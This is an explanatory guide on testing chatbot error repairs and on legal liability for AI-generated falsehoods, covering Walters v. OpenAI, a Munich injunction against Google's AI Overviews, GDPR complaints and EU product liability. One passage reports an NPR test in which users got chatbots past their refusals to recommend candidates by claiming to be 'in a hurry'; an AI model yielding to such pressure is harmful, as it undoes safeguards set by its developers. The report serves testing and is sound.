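The bank should read a sample of the answers any filter blocks. Suppose 180 of 200 blocked answers were right and 20 were wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the filter only breaks even, because it gives up 180 points to avoid losing 180. With a lower penalty, it does more harm than good.

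### Testing other wordings

A repair that works for the reported question can fail when someone asks it differently. The bank should test paraphrases, other languages, questions that assume the error ("Why did you charge me when transfers to Serbia are free?") and follow-ups in which the customer insists after the first reply. It should also test related questions, such as the fee for transfers to Germany, to check that the repair doesn't block true answers.

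Users can get past a chatbot's refusal with little pressure. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which NPR, the US public broadcaster, asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to at least some of the test voters. The companies had political reasons for these refusals, so the test did not measure hallucination, but a block on a false answer can fail in the same way.

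Developers already test several wordings. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes more than 200 prompts about the US midterm elections, each with three variations. The company's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 models searched the web for 92% and 95% of such questions. These rates measure whether the repair was applied, but not whether the answers were right, because a model can search and still misread a deadline.

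Confirming that a rare error is fixed takes as many runs as reproducing it, because 60 runs without the error would barely rule out the old rate of one answer in 20. The bank should keep the questions and ask them again whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change.

### An app and a developer interface can differ

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a deployer's software send questions directly to the model. The developer's own app may add instructions, filters and search settings that the API lacks. Ars Technica reported at the time that ChatGPT's block on names did not apply to OpenAI's API.

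This difference was central to a dispute about voting information in 2026. The US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, with questions taken from Google's suggested searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

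According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers about voting contained false or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through the API. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot tell how many questions it covered or how close the results were.

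Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Tech Policy Press's *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes election banners that use data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude.ai's default instructions for handling requests for voting advice. In an earlier test, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the ChatGPT and Claude apps sometimes gave more accurate answers than the API versions had months before. But that test had only six questions, and the time between the two rounds could also explain the improvement.

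Whoever is right about Claude, a deployer that buys API access should not rely on results from the app. It should run the same questions through the API and the app on the same day, with search on and off, and ask the supplier which safeguards the deployer must add.

The Spanish results are another reason to test each version that customers use. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A firm that tested only in English would have missed most of these failures.

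### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

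The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and the version he used had a knowledge cutoff that predated the lawsuit. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the terms of use warned of inaccuracies and that the output itself contained warnings and contradictions. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court considered the warnings together with what Riehl knew, and did not hold that a warning always protects a developer.

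Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate. The court answered that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence" (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court also counted OpenAI's extensive warnings as evidence against negligence.

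As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court held that OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors and warn of them showed the opposite.

The last ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual harm, and he could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. A request for a correction can affect a later claim, so the firm should record when the request arrived and how the firm responded.

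AEI, an American think tank, welcomes the ruling because it encourages firms to warn users and to invest in reducing errors. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry standard, which smaller firms may struggle to meet.

The case is a weak guide to harder ones because the only reader disbelieved the statement, the plaintiff lost nothing, and nobody challenged the developer's expert. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A firm that loses contracts because customers believed a false answer would have a much stronger claim. PPC Land, a marketing news site, mentions a lawsuit by the solar company Wolf River Electric, which says Google's AI invented a government lawsuit against it.

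### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German judges reached a different result a year later. In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, the Munich regional court granted an injunction to a publishing house and its subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, a search for the publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, had produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion of fraud.

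According to the overview, the publishers were linked to other companies and lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. The overview had mixed in information about businesses that, according to a sworn statement, had no connection to the publishers. One cited source was a law firm's warning about a different company.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The overview later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

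German courts usually treat a search engine as an intermediary for other people's pages that must act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that this protection did not cover the overview. Google's system had answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, added advice, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own statements.

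The court also reasoned that people can use the internet without AI Overviews but need search results to find anything. And if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the invented connections, because no website had made those claims.

Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it, even if readers have the chance to disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline or a short preview text, for which a publisher is responsible even if the full article corrects the impression. The overview made sense by itself and gave readers no indication that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

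TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that AI Overviews now end with a small grey notice that they may include mistakes. It is unclear whether the notice was there in January. The law firm suggests putting a prominent warning at the start, but no court has yet said that this would be enough.

The judges thought Google could check such text against the pages it was based on. This is the support check described earlier for a firm's own documents, and it should have caught the invented connections here. Applied strictly to all overviews, it would also remove many correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. That makes about half of all answers correct but unsupported. It may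 be more sensible to use the strict check only for accusations against named people and companies. Suppressing all negative statements would be worse because, as TCI Law points out, people often search to find out whether a suspicious email is a fraud.

The injunction bars Google from repeating eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, as they appeared in the AI Overviews. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for members of Google's management. The court declined to limit the order to Germany. It did not order Google to stop offering AI Overviews, or to pay damages, which this urgent procedure does not cover.

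The court ruled against Google even though the overview had changed. It found a continuing risk of repetition because Google could not reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. Under German law, a defendant usually removes that risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and Google had not signed one.

Two of the publishers' requests failed because the publishers had not shown that a claim about cooperation with a debt collector was false, and another claim did not appear in either overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

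The order is provisional, and a full case could lead to a different result. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. Google had one month to do so. TCI Law says it is not known whether Google filed the appeal.

Other German courts have taken similar positions. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a Hamburg decision on a claim a chatbot made up and a May 2026 decision in Hamm based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may rule on AI-generated statements whatever happens in the Munich case.

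### Data-protection complaints

The Munich court did not apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the GDPR protects people, not companies. It requires firms to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. It also gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

In April 2024, the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person, the same problem as with Hood. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to its counterpart in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. In March 2025, the Irish regulator said it was still handling the case.

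That month, noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model, and asked the regulator to order that information deleted and impose a fine. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision on accuracy.

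Italy's regulator obtained changes more quickly. In March 2023 it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because ChatGPT's answers about people could be false. To have the order lifted, OpenAI had to, among other things, let people have false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned in Italy about a month later. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The fine mainly concerned other matters, such as the legal basis for training, so it is a poor guide to liability for hallucinations.

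In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that warning users about possible errors helps but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's authority has argued that they do not, which would limit a person's rights to the inputs and outputs. The Board decided in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model, and that an authority could in some cases order a developer to delete a model trained unlawfully.

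### When care is a defence and when it is not

The *Walters* and Munich decisions are consistent because they applied different rules to different requests. The plaintiff in *Walters* sought money and had to show that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. The publishers in Munich wanted Google to stop, and they did not have to prove carelessness because a German court can prohibit a false statement regardless of fault.

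A firm needs different records for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Does reasonable care matter? | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation, as in *Walters* | Yes | Tests before release, known error rates, safeguards considered, warnings as users saw them |
| Careless advice to a customer, as with Air Canada | Yes | Comparisons of answers with the firm's terms, complaints and response times |
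| German order to stop a false statement | No | The answer as displayed, its sources, evidence that it was true |
| German fine for breaking that order | Yes | Repeated tests after the repair, in other wordings, and the response to any recurrence |
| Correction of personal data under the GDPR | Not for the right to correction itself | The request, the reply, the change made and tests that it worked |

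When a court has to decide whether the bank took care, an average error rate is rarely enough. The bank would need to show what it knew about errors in fees, what other banks were doing, and why it chose its threshold. If its tests had found that 5% of fee answers were wrong and nobody acted, the test records would help the customer. This is a reason to act on test results rather than avoid testing, since a firm without any tests would struggle to show that it took care.

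When liability does not depend on how careful a company was, the best evidence concerns the individual statement. In the Munich case, the most damaging accusations were legally presumed false unless Google could show that they were probably true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court also noted that Google had not shown that it or its system had checked the statements. A saved record comparing each accusation with its source could have helped only if the source was reliable, and evidence of good overall accuracy would not have helped.

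The dates of complaints matter in both cases. The Munich judges considered whether Google's duty to check began only when someone reported an error, but they did not need to decide because the publishers had reported the error twice. A firm should therefore be able to show when a report arrived, who looked at it, and when the false answer last appeared.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will also impose liability without fault for software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, such as a £12 fee.

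A dangerous dose from the pharmacy's assistant could lead to such a claim, although it is not yet clear how courts will distinguish a defective product from false information. Test records would matter, even though having taken care is no defence, because a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. If the producer fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective unless the producer proves otherwise.
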